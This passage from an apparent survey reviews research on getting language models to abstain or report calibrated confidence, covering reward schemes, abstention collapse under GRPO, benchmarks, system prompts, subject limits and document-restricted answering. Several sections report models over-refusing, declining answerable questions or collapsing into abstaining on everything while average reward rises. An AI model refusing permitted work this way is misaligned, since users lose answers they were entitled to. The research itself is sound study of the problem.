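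Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, in two experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. They then tested each trained model on its own kind of task and on several other question sets.

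| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
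| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward lowered ECE on the training task, so it didn't make calibration worse everywhere. However, after training, accuracy and ECE added up to almost exactly 100% on HotpotQA, which suggests that the model assigned near-certainty to every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tasks. Correcting reward-model scores, as Leng and colleagues did, had barely changed the AUROC. The reward also affected calibration more than the prompt did. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

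RLCR also made the model's confidence more consistent. On HotpotQA, its confidence in conflicting answers to the same question added up to about 100%, as it should, though on unfamiliar tasks the totals were still too high.

An ECE of 0.21 on other tasks is far from good calibration, and RLCR doesn't remove false statements by itself. The trained model still gets 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, but it states its confidence in each answer. A user can treat low confidence as a warning, and a program can hide answers below a set level.

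### Training on every confidence target

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried training on the confidence targets directly. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another small open model, a different random target with each mathematics problem and rewarded it using the formula from Kalai and colleagues. The model didn't learn behavioural calibration. Changing the target in the prompt had little effect on how often it refused, and it refused too often even at a target of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

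They had more success when they had the model state a confidence $q$ and decided afterwards whether it should abstain. To compute a reward for $q$, they scored the answer at every target $t$ from 0 to 1, treating the model as abstaining whenever $q$ was below $t$, and averaged the results. They rescaled the scores so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$, which leaves the threshold at $t$. The average is $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one.

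This is exactly the RLCR reward, so training a model with RLCR in effect prepares it for every confidence target at once, all weighted equally.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. They measured calibration with a smoothed ECE, which doesn't depend on how one groups the answers. Compared with ordinary right-or-wrong training, the new reward lowered this error from 0.560 to 0.177. It also raised the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.79 to 0.90. Accuracy was 39.5%, against 36.1% with the ordinary reward. GPT-5 solved 68.0% of the problems and had a similar calibration error of 0.160, but its AUROC was only 0.71 when the researchers asked for its confidence.

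The model's calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.459, close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.451 but well above Grok-4's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098. The result is therefore less impressive than the abstract suggests in describing it as on par with Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.459 suggests that its average confidence was around 50%. The AUROC is better evidence of transfer, since it rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70 afterwards even though the model had trained only on mathematics.

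Wu and colleagues also estimated the model's confidence from the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward as the model writes. The critic's prediction had the lowest calibration error of all on BeyondAIME, at 0.061, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.665. The confidence that the model stated in words transferred better to unfamiliar questions.

### A fixed reward for abstaining

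The simplest way to put the penalty into training is to let the model abstain and give abstention a fixed reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the confidence-target rule with $t=0.5$. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already post-trained as assistants, on a set of factual questions called CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The figures below are averages over all four sets, given as right / wrong / abstained. In some tests the model could consult retrieved documents.

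| Model and setting | Prompt only | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8% | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0% | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5% |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9% | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8% | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5% |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2% | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1% | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8% |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9% | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0% | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8% |

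The middle column supports the claim that right-or-wrong rewards train models to guess. Both models could abstain before training, but they almost never did after training with the ordinary reward. In three of the four settings, this training raised the share of wrong answers as well as right ones.

The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half in every setting, but it also produced between 6 and 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong reward. That is a fairer comparison than the prompt-only results, which make the loss look small, because the right-or-wrong reward shows how many questions the same model could get right after similar training. The model was selective about which answers it withheld. Llama without documents lost about 6 right answers and 43 wrong ones, whereas withholding the same number at random would have lost about 18 right answers.

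Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstention earns $a$ points and an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering has the higher expected score when $p-(1-p)>a$, or $p>(1+a)/2$. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore set the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with documents, Llama's abstention rate rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. Selective accuracy, calculated from these figures, was 68%, 74% and 76%. A developer can apparently adjust a model's caution this way, but raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 withheld six right answers per 100 questions and prevented fewer than four wrong ones.

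### Learning to abstain on everything

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had worse results with the same reward in *KARL*. They trained the same two models on 19,200 items from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and compared the reward with two alternatives. The results are for unseen questions from that set, again given as right / wrong / abstained.

| Training | Llama | Qwen |
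|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0% | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0% | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0% |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6% | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6% | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5% |

Qwen gave about half as many right answers as before training and less than a third as many as it did with the right-or-wrong reward. When Gao and colleagues reduced the number of questions per training step to 64, abstention quickly reached 100% and learning stopped.

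They trace this to the way the algorithm compares answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Wei and colleagues also used, samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a group contains three wrong answers and one abstention, with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0, the abstention scores about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6, so training makes abstention more likely. Early in training, most of the groups that affect how often the model abstains are like this one, with no right answers, so the model moves towards abstaining before it has had much chance to improve its answers. Once every sample is an abstention, every reward is 0 and the model has nothing to learn from, because no answer scores better than the rest.

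This still doesn't explain why a model would stop answering questions that it usually gets right, since answering those earns points. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give an explanation. Let $a$ be the probability that the model attempts a question, and write it as $a=1/(1+e^{-v})$, so that a higher $v$ means a greater readiness to answer. With a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer, training pushes $v$ by an amount proportional to

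$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[\,p-\lambda(1-p)-\beta(v-v_0)\bigr]$$

The first part of the bracket is the expected score for answering. The last part comes from the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, whose readiness was $v_0$. The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both parts and approaches zero as the model stops answering, so the reward for attempting an easy question and the pull back towards the starting model both shrink.

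If $v$ were separate for each question, the model would learn which questions to answer. But training on one question also changes how readily the model answers others. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and a wrong answer loses 4.5 points. Attempting an easy question then earns 0.45 points on average, and attempting a hard one loses 3.4. Answering only the easy half would be best, earning about 0.23 points per question. But attempting everything loses about 1.5 points per question, so training at first pushes the model strongly to answer fewer questions of both kinds. If the model ends up abstaining on every question, its average reward rises from −1.5 to 0, which looks like progress on the training curve. In a simulation with this mixture, the model trained with the penalty answered nothing, even when it had a strong signal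 of which questions were easy.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points. Across 500 unseen questions that the model was good at, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right, so it had kept the knowledge. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the difficult questions but changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that penalties on hard questions suppressed answers to easy ones.

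Collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run, the larger Qwen2.5-7B almost stopped answering within ten steps and stayed that way for about 6,000 more before recovering. The setup was also artificial, because the first token had to be one of two that stood for answering or refusing, and the researchers chose the questions so that answering all of them would lose points. However, the second condition may be common in practice. Che and colleagues note that at least 33 of the leading models tested on AA-Omniscience scored below zero with a penalty of only one point.

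GRPO can also cancel the developer's choice of penalty. If the model rarely answers, a group of $G$ samples usually contains at most one attempt. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a lone right answer scores $+\sqrt{G-1}$ and a lone wrong one $-\sqrt{G-1}$, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. Training then works as if the penalty were 1, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. A developer who chose a penalty of 9 so that the model would answer only when at least 90% certain could end up encouraging it to answer when 60% certain.

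### Keeping abstention without the collapse

KARL keeps abstention as an option, but the reward for abstaining depends on whether any sample in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1 point, and abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Training starts with this reward on half the data and a right-or-wrong reward on the other half, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain often. The rest of training uses the abstention reward on all the data.

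When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, instead of the mixture, Llama stopped abstaining altogether and never started again, because the second stage can't reward an abstention that the model never produces. When they skipped the first stage, accuracy on Natural Questions was 36.0% instead of 42.7%.

KARL recovers many of the lost right answers, but it also produces more wrong ones. Compared with the fixed reward, it raised right minus wrong answers per 100 questions on Natural Questions from 23 to 26 for Llama, but lowered them from 7 to 2 for Qwen. KARL looks better on the measure that Gao and colleagues prefer, which gives more credit for answering. Its reward also sets no clear confidence threshold for answering. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight attempts will include at least one right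 answer 83% of the time, and the reward then punishes abstention. This makes KARL a doubtful choice where wrong answers do serious harm.

Che and colleagues instead remove the option to abstain during training, so the model can't collapse into always abstaining. The model answers every question, reports its confidence, and earns a reward for correctness minus the squared error of that confidence. Once the model is in use, a separate rule hides answers whose confidence is below the chosen threshold. This method is close to RLCR but gives correctness twice the weight. With RLCR's equal weights, the expected reward is $p^2$, whose slope is $2p$, so the model has almost no incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Any weight on correctness above 1 preserves an incentive to improve on those questions.

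With this method, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to around 80% during training, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In the single 7B run, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%. Che and colleagues used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal state rather than from its words. Experiments by Damani and by Wu suggest that stated confidence can work too, though it became much less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

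The collapse is compatible with TruthRL's success. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL's penalty was 1, so GRPO's normalization didn't change the intended threshold, and that its questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them scored better than abstaining. The results on CRAG partly support the second explanation. Both untrained models gave more right answers than wrong ones on its test questions when they had documents, but more wrong than right without them. Even without documents, neither model collapsed completely, though Qwen ended up abstaining on about two thirds of the questions. The untrained models did even worse by this measure on Natural Questions, where Gao and colleagues saw the heaviest abstention.

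The fixed reward therefore seems to work when the training questions suit the model's ability, but a developer who reuses it with harder questions or a larger penalty may not get the same result. Average reward won't reveal the problem, because it rises both when a model learns to withhold wrong answers and when it stops answering. Measuring coverage, and accuracy when the model is forced to answer, would distinguish the two.

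## A system prompt that says when not to answer

Rewarding a model for abstaining means retraining it, which most businesses that use a model can't do. But they can write a system prompt that lists the situations in which it shouldn't answer. Such prompts usually reduce wrong answers, but they also make the model decline some questions it would have got right. In one test on hard mathematics, a prompt produced no abstentions. A system prompt can also limit an assistant to one subject, which can lower its overall error rate without making its answers on that subject more accurate.

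### Six kinds of question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, only some of which have a definite answer. They identified six situations in which a model should abstain.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| The question rests on a false premise | When did George Orwell write "The Adventures of Tom Sawyer"? |
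| The answer may have changed since training | What is the audience score of a television series' latest season? |
| The answer depends on opinion | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| The context lacks a necessary detail | How much of a drug, prescribed per kilogram, should a dog of unstated weight get? |
| The user's meaning is unclear | When did "we" last miss the national college basketball tournament? |

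The mathematics and science problems came from standard benchmarks, with everything before the final question deleted. One problem then read only "How many bolts in total does it take?"

A response counted as an abstention if it expressed real doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out a mistake in the question, which is broader than declining to answer. For example, "Leopards don't have wings" counted as an abstention if the user asked how fast winged leopards fly.

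A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The judge's prompt also included the correct label for the question (whether a model should abstain). Kirichenko and colleagues told the judge not to rely on this label much, but it may still have nudged borderline verdicts towards matching it.

The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that are correct. The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. Average recall was 69% for GPT-4o and 71% for Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the group. Size made little difference, as Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Precision was close to 100% on most datasets, so without special instructions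 the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

### Reasoning models and missing information

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before giving its final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary assistants they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
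| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from it | 80% | 43% |

Recall drops by 24 percentage points on average. The paper calls this 24%, but relative to the starting values it is about a third. When asked about the bolts, s1.1 treated the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. On a calculus problem about a sliding ladder, s1.1 wrote several times in its working that the ladder's length was missing, then chose option B. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

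Part of the drop may come from the test procedure. The researchers stopped s1.1's reasoning by adding the words "Final Answer:" to its output, which invites a definite answer. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered recall only slightly when they measured it separately in Tülu 3, a family of models with a published version from each stage of training. Recall fell from 53% to 51% in the small model and from 67% to 66% in the large one. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, but no non-reasoning version of it was available for comparison.

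Later studies usually find that reasoning reduces abstention, but not in every model.

- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models from six families with their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining relative to answering, but the ordinary models' strength at abstaining came from only four of the six pairs.
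- In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which used medical questions, turning on reasoning made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain, and effects varied between model families.
- In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which used questions about a robot's surroundings, reasoning helped the smallest models a little and made the larger ones worse.

The result also depends on what counts as abstention. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on features added to the video game Minecraft after the models' training data ended. One question was how much protection copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is 4 points, but Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on and pages from before the update supplied, replied that the item didn't exist and so provided 0.

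Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as an error because the model had no information showing that the item wasn't real. Without documents, reasoning lowered correct abstention in eight of the 13 models with optional reasoning, by 14 points on average, and raised it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became denials. With documents, the effect varied between models. When they instead counted denials as abstentions, as *AbstentionBench* would for a premise that really is false, their findings on reasoning changed. Some reasoning models may therefore still detect a problem with a question but respond that the item doesn't exist instead of saying that they don't know the answer.

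A model can also abstain less without hallucinating more. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning reduced hallucination in long answers, though more reasoning didn't always reduce it further.

### Listing the situations in the prompt

Kirichenko and colleagues then gave the models a system prompt that covers most of the six situations. Under this prompt, the model should respond "I don't know" instead of guessing if there isn't enough evidence for an answer. It should ask for clarification if a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a mistake. It should pick an option in a multiple-choice question only if the question provides enough information. The prompt also gives a knowledge cutoff date and ends with a reminder to be helpful above all.

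The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, and Kirichenko and colleagues report no significant loss of precision. They show the sizes of these changes only in charts. They conclude that the prompt is useful in practice but unlikely to fix the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

A system prompt can make a model decline more answerable questions even if its abstention precision barely changes. Suppose a test contains 50 questions that call for abstention and 50 that are answerable. Without the prompt, the model abstains on 25 of the questions that call for it and 2 of the answerable ones. With the prompt, it abstains on 40 and 4. Recall rises from 50% to 80% and precision falls only from 93% to 91%, but the model declines twice as many answerable questions.

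Precision also depends on the proportion of questions that are unanswerable. If only 50 of 1,000 real questions were unanswerable, the same model would decline 40 of them and 76 of the other 950, and its precision would be 34%. An operator should therefore measure the share of answerable questions that the model declines, which doesn't depend on that proportion.

### Abstaining more without knowing more

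Listing situations that call for "I don't know" in a system prompt makes that response more likely, although the list can't supply missing facts such as the ladder's length or the host of a future Olympics. If the model has already detected signs that information is missing, as s1.1 did with the ladder, the prompt may also give those signs more weight in the final answer. Only this second effect makes abstention more selective, because the first can make the model more reluctant to answer any question.

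Instructing a model to abstain doesn't guarantee that it will use the information it has about whether it can solve a problem. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, adapted the *AbstentionBench* prompt to competition mathematics and gave it to four open reasoning models. None abstained on any problem it failed to solve. Yet a simple classifier could predict with 97% to 99% accuracy whether a model would solve a problem, using the model's internal state before it began reasoning. When the classifier predicted failure, the researchers started the response with an admission that the problem was too hard. The models then abstained on 97% to 99% of the problems they had failed, and accuracy fell by at most about three points.

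The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prompt because the researchers limited responses to 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and in most failed attempts the model reached the limit before giving a final answer. Even so, about 15% of GPT-oss-20B's failed attempts finished within the longer limit, and the model abstained in none of them. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their classifier may partly detect how hard a problem is in general, not what a particular model can do.

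### Selective or merely reluctant

To show that an instruction makes a model selective, researchers have to compare the answers the model withholds with those a random filter would withhold.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested this check on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. The prompts told each model to list the information needed to answer a question and rate its confidence in each item from 0 to 1. If the average was below 0.9, the system abstained. Otherwise the model answered using the items it had accepted. The table gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The right answers are calculated from Şenol's accuracy and coverage figures.

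| Questions and models | Model must answer | With the self-check |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, average of 11 models | 86.9 / 13.1 / 0% | 78.6 / 8.9 / 12.3% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-5.5 | 89.5 / 10.5 / 0% | 83.2 / 8.7 / 8.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Claude 5 Sonnet | 89.2 / 10.8 / 0% | 83.1 / 8.7 / 8.2% |
| Natural Questions, average of five models | 58.8 / 41.2 / 0% | 55.6 / 27.4 / 17.0% |

On TruthfulQA, 31% of the abstentions were on questions that the model otherwise got wrong, while 13% of all its answers were wrong. The abstentions were therefore better targeted than random ones, but on average the self-check still removed about two right answers for every wrong one, and more than three for GPT-5.5. Using it with GPT-5.5 on such questions makes sense only if a wrong answer does over three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

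The tradeoff was much better on Natural Questions, where the models made many more errors. Wrong answers fell by 13.8 per 100 questions, while right answers fell by only 3.2. Some of this gain may come from better answers, because the self-check also changes how the model writes its response.

Changing the threshold gave little control over coverage. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 raised coverage on TruthfulQA from 87.6% to 93.7%, but lowering it further to 0.5 added less than one percentage point, because the models' confidence ratings clustered near the top of the scale. When answering directly, eight of the 11 models got between 89.0% and 89.2% of TruthfulQA questions right, including Claude 5 Sonnet and the much smaller and older Mistral 7B. A ceiling in the questions or the scoring seems a more likely explanation than equal ability, so these scores are of little use for comparing the models.

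### An instruction with a gate behind it

An operator can also add a gate, a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with such a gate, and with both together. The gate combines three scores between 0 and 1: agreement among three sampled answers ($A$), stability when the question is reworded ($P$) and overlap between the answer's words and the supplied text ($C$). It blocks an answer if

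$$1-\frac{A+P+C}{3}>0.55$$

The main test had only 50 items, ten each of five kinds. One kind was answerable. The other four had a missing answer, conflicting sources, related but unhelpful text, or a user who demanded a confident answer without evidence. Hintsanen counted an answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained. All three models were older OpenAI models.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Gate | Both |
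|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

The instruction accounted for nearly all of the effect. The gate let through 70% of the conflicting-evidence items for both GPT-4o models, because a model that consistently repeats one of two conflicting sources scores well on all three measures.

Under the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable items, which is statistically compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The overall accuracy of 98% is also less impressive given that 40 of the 50 items called for abstention. A program that declined everything would have scored 80% with no hallucinations.

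A second test used 100 TruthfulQA questions without any supplied text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. Under the instruction, both GPT-4o models abstained every time, and GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 questions. The gate blocked at least 98 answers from each model. But $C$ is always zero when there is no supplied text, so an answer gets through only if $A$ and $P$ add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. The test shows that weaker models may not obey an instruction and that a gate can enforce one. It can't show whether the instruction or the gate separates true answers from false ones, because the right response was always to abstain.

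Stricter wording can make models decline much more than one in ten of the items they could have answered. Thakur and colleagues found that a prompt confining models to the supplied text made them decline many answerable questions on *DeclineCraft*.

### Assistants limited to one subject

Many assistants have a narrower instruction, to answer only questions about one subject or product. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant that helps scientists submit protein structures to a public archive. A small extra step classifies each message as on or off topic before the assistant searches its documents. The system prompt separately covers on-topic questions that the documents don't answer.

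Accuracy is only one reason to tell a model when not to answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform's assistant offering treatment advice, which could breach regulations or professional rules even if the advice is correct.

A model told when not to answer can make two kinds of error, refusing permitted questions and answering forbidden ones. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which proposes a filter for off-topic requests, distinguishes these as false rejects and false accepts. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which studies models that also process images, weighs refusals of forbidden questions against refusals of permitted ones. Questions close to the boundary are the hardest to sort. In an example from *OffTopicEval* (2025), an assistant for children's nutrition is asked about diagnosing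 diabetes in adults, which is related to its subject but outside it.

These measures show whether the model accepts the right questions, but not whether it answers the accepted ones more accurately. An overall error rate can't show this either, because a subject limit changes which questions the model attempts. Suppose users ask 100 questions, 60 on the permitted subject and 40 on others. The model gets 10% of the first group wrong and 30% of the second. The operator then adds a limit that makes the model decline all 40 off-subject questions and leaves its answers to the other 60 unchanged.

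| | No limit | Subject limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the permitted subject | 6 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Wrong on other subjects | 12 of 40 | 0 of 40, all declined |
| Wrong among questions attempted | 18% | 10% |
| Wrong among all questions | 18% | 6% |
| Wrong among permitted questions | 10% | 10% |

The operator could report that errors fell by two thirds, although someone who asks only permitted questions is as likely to get a wrong answer as before. The error rate among attempted questions could fall even if the limit made permitted answers worse. If nine of the 60 permitted answers were wrong instead of six, the error rate on the permitted subject would rise from 10% to 15%, but the rate among all attempted questions would still fall from 18% to 15%.

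A limit might improve permitted answers by making the user's meaning clearer. At the protein archive, for example, "deposit" means submitting a structure, not paying money into a bank. The limit might also make permitted answers worse if the model starts declining ordinary questions near the boundary. No known controlled study separates these effects from the change in the mix of questions, although one may exist. Such a study would need to put the same permitted questions to the same model with and without the limit, and count wrong answers and refusals separately.

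## A model confined to supplied documents

Many businesses give a model their own documents or web search results and instruct it to answer only from those, because documents can supply facts that an instruction can't. This restriction prevents many errors caused by missing knowledge, and in recent tests web search also removed most references to sources that don't exist. It works less well when the documents lack the answer or the model misreports a real source, and it can't correct errors in the documents themselves.

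### From question to answer

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a separate program finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) tested a typical RAG system on questions about government policy.

1. A program divides the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
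2. When a user asks a question, the program converts it in the same way and compares it with every passage. The usual measure for a question $q$ and a passage $d$ is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

3. The program selects the passages with the highest similarity. Foo and colleagues used the top five.
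4. It inserts these into the prompt with the question, usually alongside an instruction to rely on them.
5. The model writes its answer from this longer prompt.

If the collection is small, the operator can put all of it in the prompt and skip the search. Another method, HyDE, has a model draft hypothetical answers first, and the program then looks for passages that resemble the drafts.

The search can fail because similarity reflects a passage's topic rather than whether it answers the question. The last step can also fail because nothing restricts the model to the passages. It can still draw on what it learned in training, and it may not follow an instruction to use only the supplied text.

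### Supported answers and true answers

An answer is supported if the passage contains enough information to reach it, whether or not the answer is true. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between support and truth with questions about the minimum wage in a particular place on a particular date. California's minimum wage was $9 an hour on 1 January 2015 and $10 a year later. If a user asks about 2015, four things can happen.

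| Passage supplied | Model's answer | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$9 on 1 January 2015" | $9 | Yes | Yes |
| "$10 on 1 January 2015" (a mistake) | $10 | Yes | No |
| "$10 on 1 January 2016" | $9, remembered from training | No | Yes |
| "$10 on 1 January 2016" | $10 | No | No |

A source restriction is meant to ensure that the supplied documents support the model's answers. It makes those answers more likely to be true only if the documents are accurate and apply to the question. In the third row, the restriction would make the model withhold a correct answer. An operator might still want that, because neither the operator nor the user can tell from the answer alone that the model remembered correctly.

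### When the passages lack the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the supplied text was enough to answer them. They call a context sufficient if a plausible answer follows from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer doesn't have to be correct, only supported by the text, so a program can apply the test to live questions that have no reference answer.

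The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the questions, after checking that it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Insufficient context was common even in standard benchmarks. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55% came with too little information.

The models were from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. When the context was insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining, especially on questions that required several facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it got fewer of these questions right. Wrong answers usually outnumbered abstentions even when the context was sufficient, so better search wouldn't have solved the whole problem.

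Supplying passages also lowered each model's overall rate of abstention.

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence and lead it to answer when it shouldn't. That is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. They include questions whose passages contained the answer, which a model should abstain on less often, and GPT-4o's abstention rate hardly changed. A better test would compare a model's confidence when it is given unhelpful passages with its confidence when it is given none.

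The models also correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think this is mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. Some questions were also easy to guess, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, and sometimes the passage supplied the one fact missing from what the model had learned.

An operator who blocked every answer given with insufficient context would lose these right answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from two signals, the sufficiency label and the answering model's own confidence. At most levels of coverage, using both signals gave selective accuracy at least as high as using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 2 27B over part of the coverage range on HotpotQA, but there was no gain on Musique, where Gemma got only 18% of the questions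 right.

### Removing the fact on purpose

Sorting questions afterwards leaves some doubt about what the passages contained. To avoid this, Foo and colleagues wrote 331 questions from Singapore government documents on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. For each question, they deleted the one fact that answered it and left the rest of the collection in place. A model that followed the source restriction would therefore abstain every time.

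They compared two main prompts for GPT-4o. In the basic one, they asked it to cite its sources and to indicate when it found no relevant information. In the conservative one, they told it to rely strictly on the supplied text and to abstain explicitly if the information wasn't there. The figures below are given as right / wrong / abstained and are calculated from their published rates, with partly correct answers counted as right.

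| Text supplied | Basic prompt | Conservative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 / 74.6 / 1.8% | Not tested |
| Whole collection | 19.3 / 54.1 / 26.6% | 12.7 / 38.1 / 49.2% |
| Top five passages | 17.8 / 42.0 / 40.2% | 13.0 / 26.3 / 60.7% |
| Top five passages, HyDE | 13.9 / 47.1 / 39.0% | 10.9 / 29.0 / 60.1% |

With the top five passages, the conservative prompt prevented about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about five right ones. Because most of the model's answers were wrong, a random filter that withheld the same number would have had a similar effect, leaving about 12 right answers and 28 wrong ones, compared with the 13 and 26 that remained. Selective accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 33.1%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few questions. When the prompt contained the whole collection, selective accuracy fell slightly, from 26.3% to 25.0%. The stricter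 wording seems mostly to have raised the model's threshold for answering, with little effect on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

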